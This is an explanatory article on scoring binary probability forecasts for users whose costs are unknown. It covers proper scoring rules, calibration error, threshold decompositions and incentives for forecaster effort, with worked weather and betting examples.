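# Scoring binary forecasts for decision-makers whose utilities are unknown

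## What does it mean to score a forecast for people whose goals are unknown?

A probability forecast gives the chance, between 0 and 1, that an event will happen. Weather services issue such forecasts every day, doctors use them for the risk that a tumour is malignant, and people act on them. A forecast of a 0.3 chance of rain isn't proved wrong by either rain or dry weather, so judging a forecaster requires a record of many forecasts and their outcomes, and a rule that turns the record into a grade. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had been arguing about how to verify weather forecasts for more than half a century, and that one of the main complaints was that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful.

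Useful to whom is the difficulty. The evaluator often has no idea what the people acting on a forecast stand to gain or lose.

### One forecast, three readers

Suppose a forecaster announces each morning a probability p that it will rain that afternoon. After reading the forecast, a farmer decides whether to cover raisins drying outdoors, the organiser of an open-air show decides whether to hire a marquee, and a picnicker decides whether to eat indoors. Each precaution costs an amount C whether or not it rains. Anyone who skips theirs loses a larger amount L if it rains.

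If an event has probability p and causes an unprotected user a loss L, skipping the precaution costs p × L on average, while taking it costs C for certain. Protecting is the better choice when p exceeds C/L. This ratio is the user's threshold, the probability at which a user with two actions switches from one to the other. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, which dates back to the 1920s. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists thresholds that earlier researchers estimated for real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Richardson also concedes that little is generally known about the costs and losses of individual users.

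We can measure each person's costs in units of their own loss, so that L = 1. The farmer has C = 0.03, as in Richardson's list. The organiser has C = 0.3 for hiring the marquee, and the picnicker has C = 0.7 because eating indoors is nearly as bad as getting wet. On a morning with a forecast of 0.5, the farmer covers the trays, the organiser hires the marquee and the picnicker eats outside, and none of them has misread the forecast.

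Economists describe a user's goals with a utility function u(a, x), which gives the benefit of taking action a when the outcome is x. Here x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a precaution leaves the user better off by G when the event happens and worse off by D when it does not, the user's threshold is D/(D + G). The cost-loss model is the special case where G is L − C and D is C, so the threshold is again C/L. A user with more than two actions can have several thresholds.

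*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of this problem that much of the later work shares. In each round, the forecaster reports a probability p, the user takes the action that would be best if p were the true probability, and then the outcome is revealed. Utilities lie between −1 and 1. Without some such bound, a single user with enormous stakes could make any forecasting error look arbitrarily bad.

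The assumption that users take forecasts at face value is strong, because a wary user could correct them first. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 article by the statistician Philip Dawid, mentions the common suggestion of reading "30" as "20" if it has rained on only 20 percent of the days for which the forecaster said 30 percent. But a picnicker won't have the long record this correction requires or make the effort. Kleinberg and colleagues ask what happens to a user who believes the forecast as given.

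### Regret

Perfect foresight is too much to ask of any forecaster, so users' results are usually compared with the base rate, which is the fraction of events that happened over the whole record. A user's regret, often called "external regret" in papers on the subject, is the total loss from following the forecasts minus the total loss from acting on the base rate every time. Regret is negative if the forecasts helped and positive if the user would have done better to ignore them and treat every day as average. The benchmark is a little unfair to the forecaster, since nobody knows the base rate until the record is complete, but it is also crude, since it never distinguishes one day from another.

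In an invented record of ten days, the forecaster gives a 0.2 chance of rain on five days, and it rains on one of them. On the other five days the forecast is 0.8, and it rains on three. It rains on four of the ten days, so the base rate is 0.4. The three readers fare as follows.

| User | Threshold | Loss from following the forecasts | Loss from acting on the base rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
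| Farmer | 0.03 | 0.3 (covers every day) | 0.3 (covers every day) | 0 |
| Organiser | 0.3 | 2.5 (five marquees, one soaking) | 3.0 (ten marquees) | −0.5 |
| Picnicker | 0.7 | 4.5 (five indoor lunches, one soaking) | 4.0 (four soakings) | +0.5 |

The forecasts helped the organiser, made no difference to the farmer and hurt the picnicker. On the five days when the forecast was 0.8, it rained only three times, not often enough to justify staying in for someone with a threshold of 0.7. An evaluator who knew that all the readers were organisers would approve this forecaster, but one who knew that they were all picnickers would not. An evaluator who doesn't know the readers' goals has to use a general measure, and there are two traditional kinds.

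### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The best-known is Brier's, which in its modern form is the squared distance (x − p)² between the two. A forecast of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. On the ten-day record, the penalties for the five forecasts of 0.2 add up to 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80, and those for the five forecasts of 0.8 add up to 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40, for a total of 2.20. Forecasting the base rate of 0.4 every day would have given a total of 2.40, so the forecaster did better by this measure.

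Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. He complained that they were tempted to hedge, because working out how a forecast would affect the score was often easier than working out the weather, and he thought a verification scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". His score meets that demand. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but reports q. The expected penalty is

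p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q = p. So a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The plain distance |x − p| encourages exaggeration, though it looks just as reasonable. Under it, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

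A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard modern definition, with the sign reversed so that higher scores are better. The Brier score is strictly proper. The organiser's losses in the table also form a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one, because forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8 both lead to hiring the marquee and so to the same loss.

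Brier's scores are twice as large as modern ones because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". In his 1950 example, ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, scored 0.19 on average, against 0.42 for saying 0.3 every time. By the 1970s such scores had a general theory. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how they developed in that decade into a principled way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. It credits the statistician Leonard Savage with making them, in 1971, a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

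An evaluator can choose from infinitely many proper scoring rules, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to compare them.

### Calibration

The other tradition does not ask the evaluator to choose a penalty. Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if, of all the events to which the forecaster gives a probability of 30 percent, 30 percent happen in the long run, and likewise for every other value. In practice records are finite and the match is never exact, so researchers measure the mismatch. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each value p that the forecaster used, let n be the number of times it appeared and m the number of those times that the event happened. Then

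ECE = the sum, over all values p, of |m − p × n|.

In the ten-day record, the forecast was 0.2 on five days, which predicts one rainy day, and there was one. It was 0.8 on the other five, which predicts four rainy days, and there were three. The ECE is the sum of these gaps, 0 + 1 = 1. Some papers divide by the number of rounds, T, and would report 0.1. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) does this, so readers comparing results have to check which convention each paper uses.

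Calibration is a weak requirement. Dawid noted that a forecaster who always quoted the long-term frequency of rain would meet it. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) give a starker example in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, in which it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who says 100 percent throughout the first half and 0 percent afterwards is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 50 percent every day. The two would be of very different use to the picnicker, the farmer and the organiser.

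The formula for ECE also leaves out users' gains and losses, so it is unclear at first why anyone making a decision should care about it. Kleinberg and colleagues consider this lack of a link to decisions its main weakness. Their alternative, U-calibration, measures the largest regret that any user could suffer.

### Protecting users and rewarding honesty

Discussions of forecast evaluation can easily confuse two demands on a measure. The first is that a good score should guarantee that users do well. The Brier score did not meet this demand on the ten-day record, where the forecaster scored better than the base rate but the picnicker was still worse off for following the forecasts. This demand concerns a finished record, so one can check it without asking what the forecaster believed or whether the rain had a "true" probability.

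The other demand is that the measure should reward a forecaster for reporting true beliefs. It concerns the forecaster's incentives before the outcomes are known, so it does involve probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who assesses tumours. If the hospital grades the doctor with a measure that favours a number other than the doctor's real opinion, patients are given that number instead.

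A measure can meet one of these demands and fail the other. Suppose a forecaster knows the true chance of rain, which is 0.2 on five of the ten days and 0.8 on the other five, independently from day to day. If the forecaster reports those numbers, luck alone will make the counts miss their targets, and the ECE will average about 1.31. (The ECE of 1 in the record above is thus no evidence against its forecaster.) If the forecaster instead said 0.5 every day, the ECE would average about 0.95, so the uninformative report would get the better score. Under the Brier score, the honest report does better, with an expected total of 1.6 against 2.5 for the flat one. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) compares existing measures on this point and classes proper scoring rules as truthful by definition and ECE as not truthful.

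### The order of events, and how errors grow

A forecaster's opportunities to game the score depend on when the outcomes become known. In the sequential setting, the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Weather forecasting works this way. As Dawid remarked, a forecaster does not hand in predictions for the whole coming year on 31 December. In the batch setting, the forecaster fixes all the forecasts before seeing any outcome, as when a doctor grades a stack of scans before the biopsy results come back. The flat forecast of 0.5 in the last example needs no knowledge of earlier outcomes, so it works in both settings. A sequential forecaster can also adjust later forecasts to make up for a run of bad luck.

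Researchers also make different assumptions about where the outcomes come from. When they study honesty, they usually assume that the forecaster knows the probabilities, as in the example. An honest sequential forecast is then the probability of the next event given everything that has happened so far. When they study which error a forecaster can guarantee, they typically assume that an adversary picks each outcome to make the error as large as possible. The adversary knows the forecaster's past reports but not the current one, so the forecaster can randomise to stay unpredictable. Real outcomes are rarely this unfavourable, but a guarantee against the adversary also applies to them.

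Such guarantees describe how fast the total error grows with T, the number of rounds. If the error is linear in T, such as 0.1 × T, users keep losing the same amount per round. If it grows more slowly than T, written o(T), the loss per round shrinks towards zero. Chance alone produces errors of order √T, since the number of heads in T tosses of a fair coin typically differs from T/2 by about half of √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, or 0.001 a round, while T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.01 a round. The notation O(√T) means "at most a constant times √T" and Ω(√T) means "at least a constant times √T", so comparisons of these rates ignore the constants and are reliable only when T is large. For ECE in the sequential setting, the best possible rate is still unknown. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can keep the expected total to O(T^(2/3)) against any adversary, and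 more than two decades later Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, lowered it to 0.662942288, the first explicit figure below two thirds. Dagan and colleagues also proved that an adversary can force an error of Ω(T^0.54389), so no method can guarantee O(√T) for ECE. Kleinberg and colleagues, however, achieve O(√T) regret for all users with bounded utilities at once.

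## What does a scoring rule assume about the people who will use the forecast?

The organiser's losses in the ten-day record formed a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one, and so do the losses of every user who takes forecasts at face value. Conversely, every proper scoring rule matches the losses of some user, or of a group of users with different thresholds. An evaluator who chooses the Brier score is therefore assuming a particular group of users, usually without meaning to.

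### From a user to a scoring rule

Let a(p) be the action that suits a user best when the probability of the event is p. If the forecaster reports p and the outcome is x, the user takes the action a(p) and gets the utility u(a(p), x). Changing the sign turns this utility into a penalty:

ℓ(p, x) = −u(a(p), x).

Suppose the true probability is q. A forecaster who reports q leads the user to choose a(q), which by definition maximizes expected utility at that probability. Reporting any other number p leads the user to choose a(p), whose expected utility at q can be no higher. No report therefore has a lower expected penalty than q, so the rule is proper.

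The argument does not depend on the number of actions or the size of the stakes. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that the user's regret equals the regret computed from ℓ, because the user's loss from acting on the base rate equals the loss under ℓ of a forecaster who announces the base rate every day. Foster and Hart (2026) make the same argument in *Proper Calibeating* for events with any finite number of outcomes.

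Under the scoring rule for the organiser, a forecast below 0.3 gets a penalty of 0 in dry weather and 1 in rain. A forecast of 0.3 or more gets a penalty of 0.3 either way.

### The curve behind a rule

Going from a rule back to a user takes one more idea. Suppose the forecaster reports p while the true probability is q. The expected penalty is (1 − q)ℓ(p, 0) + qℓ(p, 1). If p stays fixed and q varies, this is a straight line that runs from ℓ(p, 0) at q = 0 to ℓ(p, 1) at q = 1. Every possible report has its own line, and properness means that at each q the lowest line is the one for the report q. An honest forecaster's expected penalty,

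ℓ(p) = (1 − p)ℓ(p, 0) + pℓ(p, 1),

therefore follows the lower edge of the whole bundle of lines. (Papers use the letter ℓ for this curve as well as for the penalty itself.) The lower edge of a bundle of straight lines can only bend downwards, so the curve is concave. For the Brier score it is the arch p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5, where even an honest forecaster expects to do badly. For the organiser it is the smaller of p and 0.3, a ramp that goes flat at the threshold.

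The curve contains everything about the rule that matters. The line for the report p touches the curve at p and never dips below it, so it is the tangent there, and its two ends give back the penalties:

ℓ(p, 0) = ℓ(p) − pℓ′(p),  ℓ(p, 1) = ℓ(p) + (1 − p)ℓ′(p),

where ℓ′(p) is the slope. The Brier curve has slope 1 − 2p, and the two formulas give p² and (1 − p)², as they should. Any concave curve between 0 and 1 produces a proper scoring rule in this way. At a corner, where there is no single tangent, any line will do that touches the corner and stays on or above the curve. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, credit this correspondence to Savage's 1971 article. Savage worked with rewards instead of penalties, so the picture there is upside down and the curve is convex.

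If the curve consists of a finite number of straight pieces, we can construct the corresponding user. At each probability p, the curve follows the lowest of several lines of the form rp + s, each with its own r and s. The user has one action for each line, and loses s from that action if the event does not happen and r + s if it does. When told that the probability is p, the user expects to lose rp + s from each action and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. The user's actual loss is then exactly the penalty that the rule would have given.

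For example, the curve that is the smallest of p, 0.1 + 0.5p and 0.3 belongs to an organiser who can hire a marquee for 0.3, as before, or rent a canopy for 0.1 that halves the damage from rain. They do nothing at forecasts below 0.2, rent the canopy between 0.2 and 0.4, and hire the marquee above 0.4. The Brier curve is smooth, so no user with a finite list of actions has exactly that curve, but some user with a long enough list has one as close to it as we like.

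### Every proper rule is a crowd of thresholds

The simplest curve that gives the forecaster any incentive has a single corner. The threshold score at v has the curve −|p − v|, an upside-down V that peaks at the threshold. The formulas above turn this curve into penalties, where a negative penalty is a reward.

| Forecast | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below v | −v | 1 − v |
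| Above v | v | −(1 − v) |

This is a bet at odds set by v, and the forecast matters only for choosing which side to take.

The organiser's curve, the smaller of p and 0.3, equals 0.15 + 0.5p − 0.5|p − 0.3|. The straight part, 0.15 + 0.5p, adds 0.15 to the penalty on a dry day and 0.65 on a wet one, whatever the forecast was, so it can't change the forecaster's incentives and it cancels out of the regret. The rest is half a threshold score at 0.3. In the same way, the farmer's curve reduces to half a threshold score at 0.03 and the picnicker's to half of one at 0.7.

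The organiser with the canopy has two corners. The slope of the curve is 1 at first, 0.5 after 0.2 and 0 after 0.4, and the curve equals

0.15 + 0.5p − 0.25|p − 0.2| − 0.25|p − 0.4|.

Each corner contributes a threshold score, and its weight is half the amount by which the slope drops there. The half comes from the threshold score itself, whose slope drops by 2, from 1 to −1. Kleinberg and colleagues use this decomposition for any curve with straight pieces. On a smooth curve the slope falls a little at every point, so there is a little weight at every threshold, and the sum becomes an integral:

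ℓ(p) = a straight line + ∫ w(v) × (−|p − v|) dv, with w(v) = −ℓ″(v)/2,

where v runs from 0 to 1 and ℓ″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes.

The Brier curve p(1 − p) has second derivative −2, so its weight is 1 at every threshold. Integrating −|p − v| over v from 0 to 1 confirms this, since it gives −p²/2 − (1 − p)²/2 = p(1 − p) − 1/2, which is the Brier curve minus a constant. The logarithmic score, the other widely used rule, sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a 0.8 forecast of rain, the penalty is 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. The logarithmic curve is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its weight is 1/(2v(1 − v)), which is 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 50 at a threshold of 0.01.

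In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues trace the integral formula to work by Emir Shuford and colleagues in 1966. They credit the statistician Mark Schervish with recognizing in 1989 that it adds up yes-or-no decisions with different costs. The decisions need not belong to different people. Che and colleagues interpret the weights as one person's expectations about which decision they will face later. Schervish's integral covers rules that satisfy a mild continuity condition, with a sum of integrals for the rest. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives a version without that condition. The difference concerns forecasts exactly equal to a threshold.

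Many papers use a building block of half the size, with a penalty of v for a false alarm (a forecast above v when nothing happens), 1 − v for a miss, and 0 otherwise. It differs from half the threshold score only by a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. The weights therefore double, to 2 for the Brier score and 1/(v(1 − v)) for the logarithmic score. Flores and colleagues leave out this factor of two when they state that the Brier score equals the average loss over evenly spread thresholds, but this doesn't change which forecaster scores better.

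*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) applies this result to forecasts the evaluator can't see. The penalty at one threshold depends only on the outcome and on whether the forecast is above the threshold. An evaluator who can ask whether the hidden forecast is above a number t can therefore draw t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and record twice the penalty at t. If the forecast is 0.8 and it rains, the recorded value is 2(1 − t) when t is above 0.8 and zero otherwise, which averages 0.04. If the day is dry, the average is 0.64. These are the Brier penalties for a forecast of 0.8, so the Brier score is twice the average penalty over users whose thresholds are spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

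### What a wrong report costs

The weights also determine how much a forecaster loses by reporting something other than the truth. Let the true probability be q and the report p. Under a threshold score, the expected extra penalty is zero if p and q are on the same side of v, since the user does the same thing in either case. If they are on opposite sides, the honest forecaster expects −|q − v| and the other one expects +|q − v|, so the extra penalty is 2|q − v|. Adding up the thresholds with their weights gives

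extra penalty = ∫ 2|q − v| w(v) dv, over the thresholds v between q and p.

When an event has probability q, forecasting p instead of q adds (p − q)² to the expected loss under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score it adds q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

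| True probability | Report | Threshold score at 0.5 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

The rules have different scales, so the 0.4 in the first row isn't evidence that the threshold score is the strictest. It is more informative to compare how each rule's penalty changes between rows. From the first row to the second, the Brier penalty falls by a factor of about 1,100 and the logarithmic penalty by a factor of only 27. The second forecaster was wrong by 0.009, so the Brier penalty is tiny, but that error overstated the risk tenfold.

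Whether that deserves a heavy penalty depends on who uses the forecast. The only users who act differently on 0.01 than on 0.001 have thresholds between the two, which means an unprotected event is 100 to 1,000 times as bad for them as the precaution. Few picnickers have thresholds that low, but people who plan for dam failures may. The mistake in the first row, a forecast of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.3, is much larger, yet it harms none of the three rain-forecast readers. The farmer covers the raisins at either probability, the picnicker eats outside at either, and the organiser, whose threshold is exactly 0.3, loses nothing by either choice. The Brier score penalises the error because it would harm users with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6.

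The logarithmic score emphasizes extreme thresholds, and as a result its penalties have no upper limit. A forecaster who gives an event probability 0 and then sees it happen gets an infinite penalty. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the logarithmic weight has no finite total. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when a rule's penalties stay between −1 and 1, the slope of its curve always lies between −2 and 2, so its weights add up to at most 2. The Brier score's weights add up to 1. Under a bounded rule, an evaluator who has reached the maximum total can give more weight to one group of users only by giving less to another.

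### Choosing whom to count

Some popular measures make assumptions about users that few evaluators would defend if they were stated explicitly. Accuracy, the share of cases that a yes-or-no prediction gets right, suits a user with a threshold of 0.5, for whom a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. Flores and colleagues object that in criminal sentencing this treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They had a language model classify the evaluation methods in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers, while the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15 percent and the logarithmic score in fewer than 5 percent.

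The second most common metric at those two conferences was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to a case where it did not. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) cites the statistician David Hand's result that, for a calibrated forecaster, this too is a mixture of losses over thresholds. But the weights in the mixture depend on the forecasts themselves, so the forecasts determine how bad missing a cancer is taken to be compared with treating a healthy patient.

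Melissa Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score, by spreading its weight evenly, includes cost ratios no clinician would consider plausible. In their example, the decision to take a lymph node biopsy, only thresholds of roughly 5 to 20 percent make sense. Flores and colleagues accept the point and keep the score, but limit the weights to the plausible range. With weight 1 between 0.05 and 0.2 and none elsewhere, the penalty is the ordinary Brier penalty with any forecast outside the range moved to its nearer end, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 therefore score the same, which is reasonable because every patient and doctor with a threshold in the plausible range would make the same choice given either forecast.

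A less drastic approach is to weight some decision thresholds more heavily without excluding any. Robert Winkler's asymmetric scoring rules, from 1994, start from a baseline forecast c, such as the usual frequency of the event. In the quadratic version, the forecaster's reward is the improvement in the Brier penalty over the baseline, divided by c² if the forecast is below c and by (1 − c)² if it is above. An honest forecaster with nothing to add to the baseline expects a score of zero, and one who is certain and right scores 1 whether or not the event happens. Thresholds below c get a weight of 1/c², and those above c get 1/(1 − c)². With a baseline of 0.1, these weights are 100 and 1.23, so the rule mainly suits people whose decisions depend on whether a rare risk is even rarer than usual.

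Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen introduced the beta family of scoring rules in 2005. It weights each threshold v in proportion to v^(α−1)(1 − v)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic score, and unequal values put more weight towards one end of the threshold range. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the family to AI agents that estimate their own chance of completing a task. It suggests α = 2 and β = 4, which put the most weight on a threshold of 0.25, to emphasise overconfidence about success.

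Putting more weight on low thresholds increases the penalty for moderate overconfidence, but not for extreme overconfidence. Suppose an agent forecasts its own success, and the weights add up to 1 and multiply the elementary scores. If the agent reports 0.5 and fails, its penalty is 0.22 with the low-threshold weights and 0.125 with evenly spread weights. But an agent that is certain of success and fails gets a penalty of only 0.33, while one that is certain of failure and succeeds gets 0.67. Low thresholds belong to users who would rather have a false alarm than a miss. If the event is "the agent succeeds", these users lose little by trusting an agent that fails, so an evaluator worried about misplaced trust should put more weight on high thresholds.

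Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, considers an evaluator who has several candidate distributions of users' thresholds and no view on which is right. The total weight is fixed, and the scoring rule must keep some minimum weight at every threshold to stay strictly proper. The best design takes the highest value among the candidate distributions at each threshold, scales the result to fit the fixed total, and raises it to the minimum wherever it falls short.

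In Sharma's example, one group of users has thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and another has thresholds spread evenly between 0.75 and 1. The scoring rule must give every threshold a weight of at least 1, with a total weight of 2. (The Brier score also has a total of 2 here, because Sharma uses the smaller building block.) The solution is a weight of 1.75 in the lower half, 3.5 in the top quarter and 1 in the gap. Each group's average excess loss, compared with knowing the true probabilities, is then at most 8/7 times the forecaster's excess penalty. For the Brier score, the factor is 2. The guarantee covers groups whose thresholds are spread out, but not a user with one exact threshold.

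In Sharma's simulations, a better guarantee did not lead to better forecasts. With three overlapping groups, the factor in the guarantee fell from 1.75 for the Brier score to 1.22 for the new rule. Sharma then trained simple models with each rule on 20 artificial data sets in each of two settings. When the model had the right form, the logarithmic score gave the lowest loss to the worst-off group, although the differences were small compared with the variation between data sets. When the model had the wrong form, the new rule and the Brier score were nearly tied, and both did better than the logarithmic score. The weights determine which mistakes count most, but a model that can't represent the truth will make mistakes whatever the weights, and the new rule didn't reliably shift those mistakes away from the users Sharma wanted to protect.

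### Paying for precision

So far we have assumed that the forecaster already has a belief, and asked only whether they will report it. Forecasters also decide how much effort to put into forming that belief, and proper rules differ greatly in how much they reward it.

A scoring rule based on the utility of a user with two actions gives the forecaster no reason to be exact. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an investor who pays an analyst 1 if the analyst's forecast of a project's success is on the right side of 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 can't do better than to report it, so the rule is proper, but any other report above 0.5, such as 0.6 or 0.9, pays the same. This doesn't hurt the investor, whose threshold is 0.5, but it might hurt users with other thresholds.

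Surprisingly, this crude rule is the best one for getting the analyst to do any work. Suppose the analyst starts at 0.5 and can buy an assessment that will move the probability to 0.75 or 0.25, each equally likely. The assessment raises the analyst's chance of receiving the payment of 1 from 0.5 to 0.75, so it is worth buying at any price up to 0.25. If the investor instead pays 1 minus the Brier penalty, an analyst who reports 0.5 without the assessment gets 0.75 for certain, and one who buys it expects 0.8125 before subtracting its price. The analyst would then pay at most 0.0625 for the assessment, a quarter as much.

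*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) proves that this holds in general when a forecaster chooses whether to pay to see a signal and the payments from the scoring rule must stay between 0 and 1. An honest forecaster's expected payment is a convex curve over their possible beliefs. The value of the signal is the average height of this curve over the beliefs that the signal might lead to, minus its height at the initial belief. Now suppose the curve is replaced with two straight lines that connect its ends to its point at the initial belief. A convex curve can't rise above a straight line between two of its points, so the replacement can't lower the average, and the height at the initial belief stays the same. The best rule is therefore a threshold score with its corner at the initial belief, whatever the other properties of the signal.

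An evaluator who doesn't know the initial belief can't tell where to put the corner. Among rules that don't depend on the initial belief, the quadratic rule is a reasonable choice, because no other can guarantee more than 32 times as much incentive. But if the best rule would give an incentive of c, the quadratic rule may give as little as c², which is a large loss when c is small. The example is this worst case, since 0.0625 is the square of 0.25.

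Bending the two straight lines slightly makes the rule strictly proper and hardly changes the incentive to gather information, so the loss of exactness is less serious than it seems. But a slight bend gives the forecaster only a slight reason to report 0.75 instead of 0.9.

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) reaches a different answer using a model in which the forecaster chooses how much to learn. A coin's chance of heads is unknown and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The forecaster may flip the coin as often as desired, paying c per flip, and then reports the probability that it lands heads tomorrow. To make the comparison fair, payments are scaled so that the expected payment is 0 for a forecaster who never flips and 1 for one who knows the chance of heads exactly.

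After n flips of a coin whose chance of heads is p, one more flip raises the expected payment by about p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2n²), where R is the convex payment curve. The forecaster stops when this gain falls below c, the cost of a flip. R″(p) is twice the threshold weight at p, so the rule pays more for precision near probabilities where it puts more weight. A threshold score puts all its weight at a single probability, so a forecaster who is confident that p is above it, or below it, has no reason to flip again.

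If each flip costs 0.0001 and the payments follow the quadratic rule, the forecaster flips a fair coin about 170 times. The number of flips is proportional to 1/√c, where c is the cost per flip, and the average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips. The average error is therefore proportional to the fourth root of c, so flips have to become 16 times cheaper for the error to halve.

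For very small c, the choice of rule then changes the average error only by a constant factor. Neyman and colleagues work out the best possible rule and find that, compared with it, the average error is about 3 percent larger under the logarithmic rule, about 10 percent larger under the quadratic rule, and about 17 percent larger under the spherical rule. The ranking changes if the evaluator minds large errors much more than small ones. For example, the quadratic rule is almost exactly optimal for minimizing the average sixteenth power of the error.

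The two models lead to different conclusions about threshold scores because the forecaster's work differs between them. When the forecaster only decides whether to read a single report, a bet on one side of the initial belief concentrates the whole payment on that decision. When the forecaster can always learn a little more, the payment has to keep rising with precision, so the rule needs weight at every threshold. Most real forecasting seems closer to the second case, though a doctor deciding whether to order a scan is in the first.

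Liu and Saona survey several recent variations. Chen and Yu (2026) put the limit on the average payment and find that the best rule still has one corner if the evaluator knows how the signal could change the forecaster's belief. They also look for the rule with the strongest worst-case incentive when the evaluator knows only a set of possible signals. Wu (2026) lets the forecaster choose the precision of a signal about a continuous quantity. The best rule then pays the whole budget for a report close enough to the truth and nothing for any other.

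All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. For example, suppose the payment is 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability of success and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 whether or not the project succeeds, and a cautious enough analyst will prefer that. Liu and Saona show how to correct the payments if the evaluator knows how cautious the analyst is, using a standard model in which a single number measures how much the analyst dislikes risk. Among the corrected rules, the one that best rewards effort again has one corner, at the initial belief.

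Only two kinds of rule stay proper whatever that number is, apart from some freedom in how to treat reports of exactly 0 or 1. The first pays the same amount for a given outcome whatever the analyst reports. The second pays a fixed higher sum if the outcome the analyst called more likely happens and a fixed lower sum if it does not, which amounts to paying for accuracy.

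## Can a good result on one scoring rule protect every user?

A proper scoring rule adds up the losses of users with different thresholds, so a forecaster can score well overall by helping most of them and hurting the rest, including the picnicker. Ten days is little evidence, and a longer record might have changed the result. But Kleinberg and colleagues show that a user can lose indefinitely while the forecaster's lead in Brier score keeps growing.

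### Right four times out of five

Suppose an event happens in exactly half of T rounds. A forecaster always says 0 or 1, and is right 80 percent of the time both when the event happens and when it doesn't. A correct forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0 and a wrong one gets 1, so the average penalty is 0.20. Forecasting the base rate of 0.5 every time would give an average penalty of 0.25.

Suppose a user has to bet in every round. A bet on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and a bet against it has the opposite payoffs. When the probability is p, betting on the event earns p − 0.1 on average and betting against it earns 0.1 − p, so the user's threshold is 0.1.

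A user who acts on the base rate bets on the event every time, earning 0.9 in half of the rounds and losing 0.1 in the other half, for an average of 0.4. A user who acts on the forecasts gets the following from every 100 rounds.

| Forecast | Outcome | Rounds | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Event happens | 40 | +36 |
| 1 | Event does not happen | 10 | −1 |
| 0 | Event happens | 10 | −9 |
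| 0 | Event does not happen | 40 | +4 |

The total is 30, or 0.3 per round. Trusting the forecaster with the better Brier score leaves this user 0.1 worse off in every round, for a regret of 0.1 × T over T rounds.

The forecasts of 0 cause the harm, because the event still happens one time in five when the forecaster says 0. That is twice this user's threshold, so the right bet is still on the event. The farmer with the raisins would lose 0.115 a day by following the same forecasts, against 0.03 by covering the trays every day. But the organiser and the picnicker would each save 0.05 a day compared with acting on the base rate.

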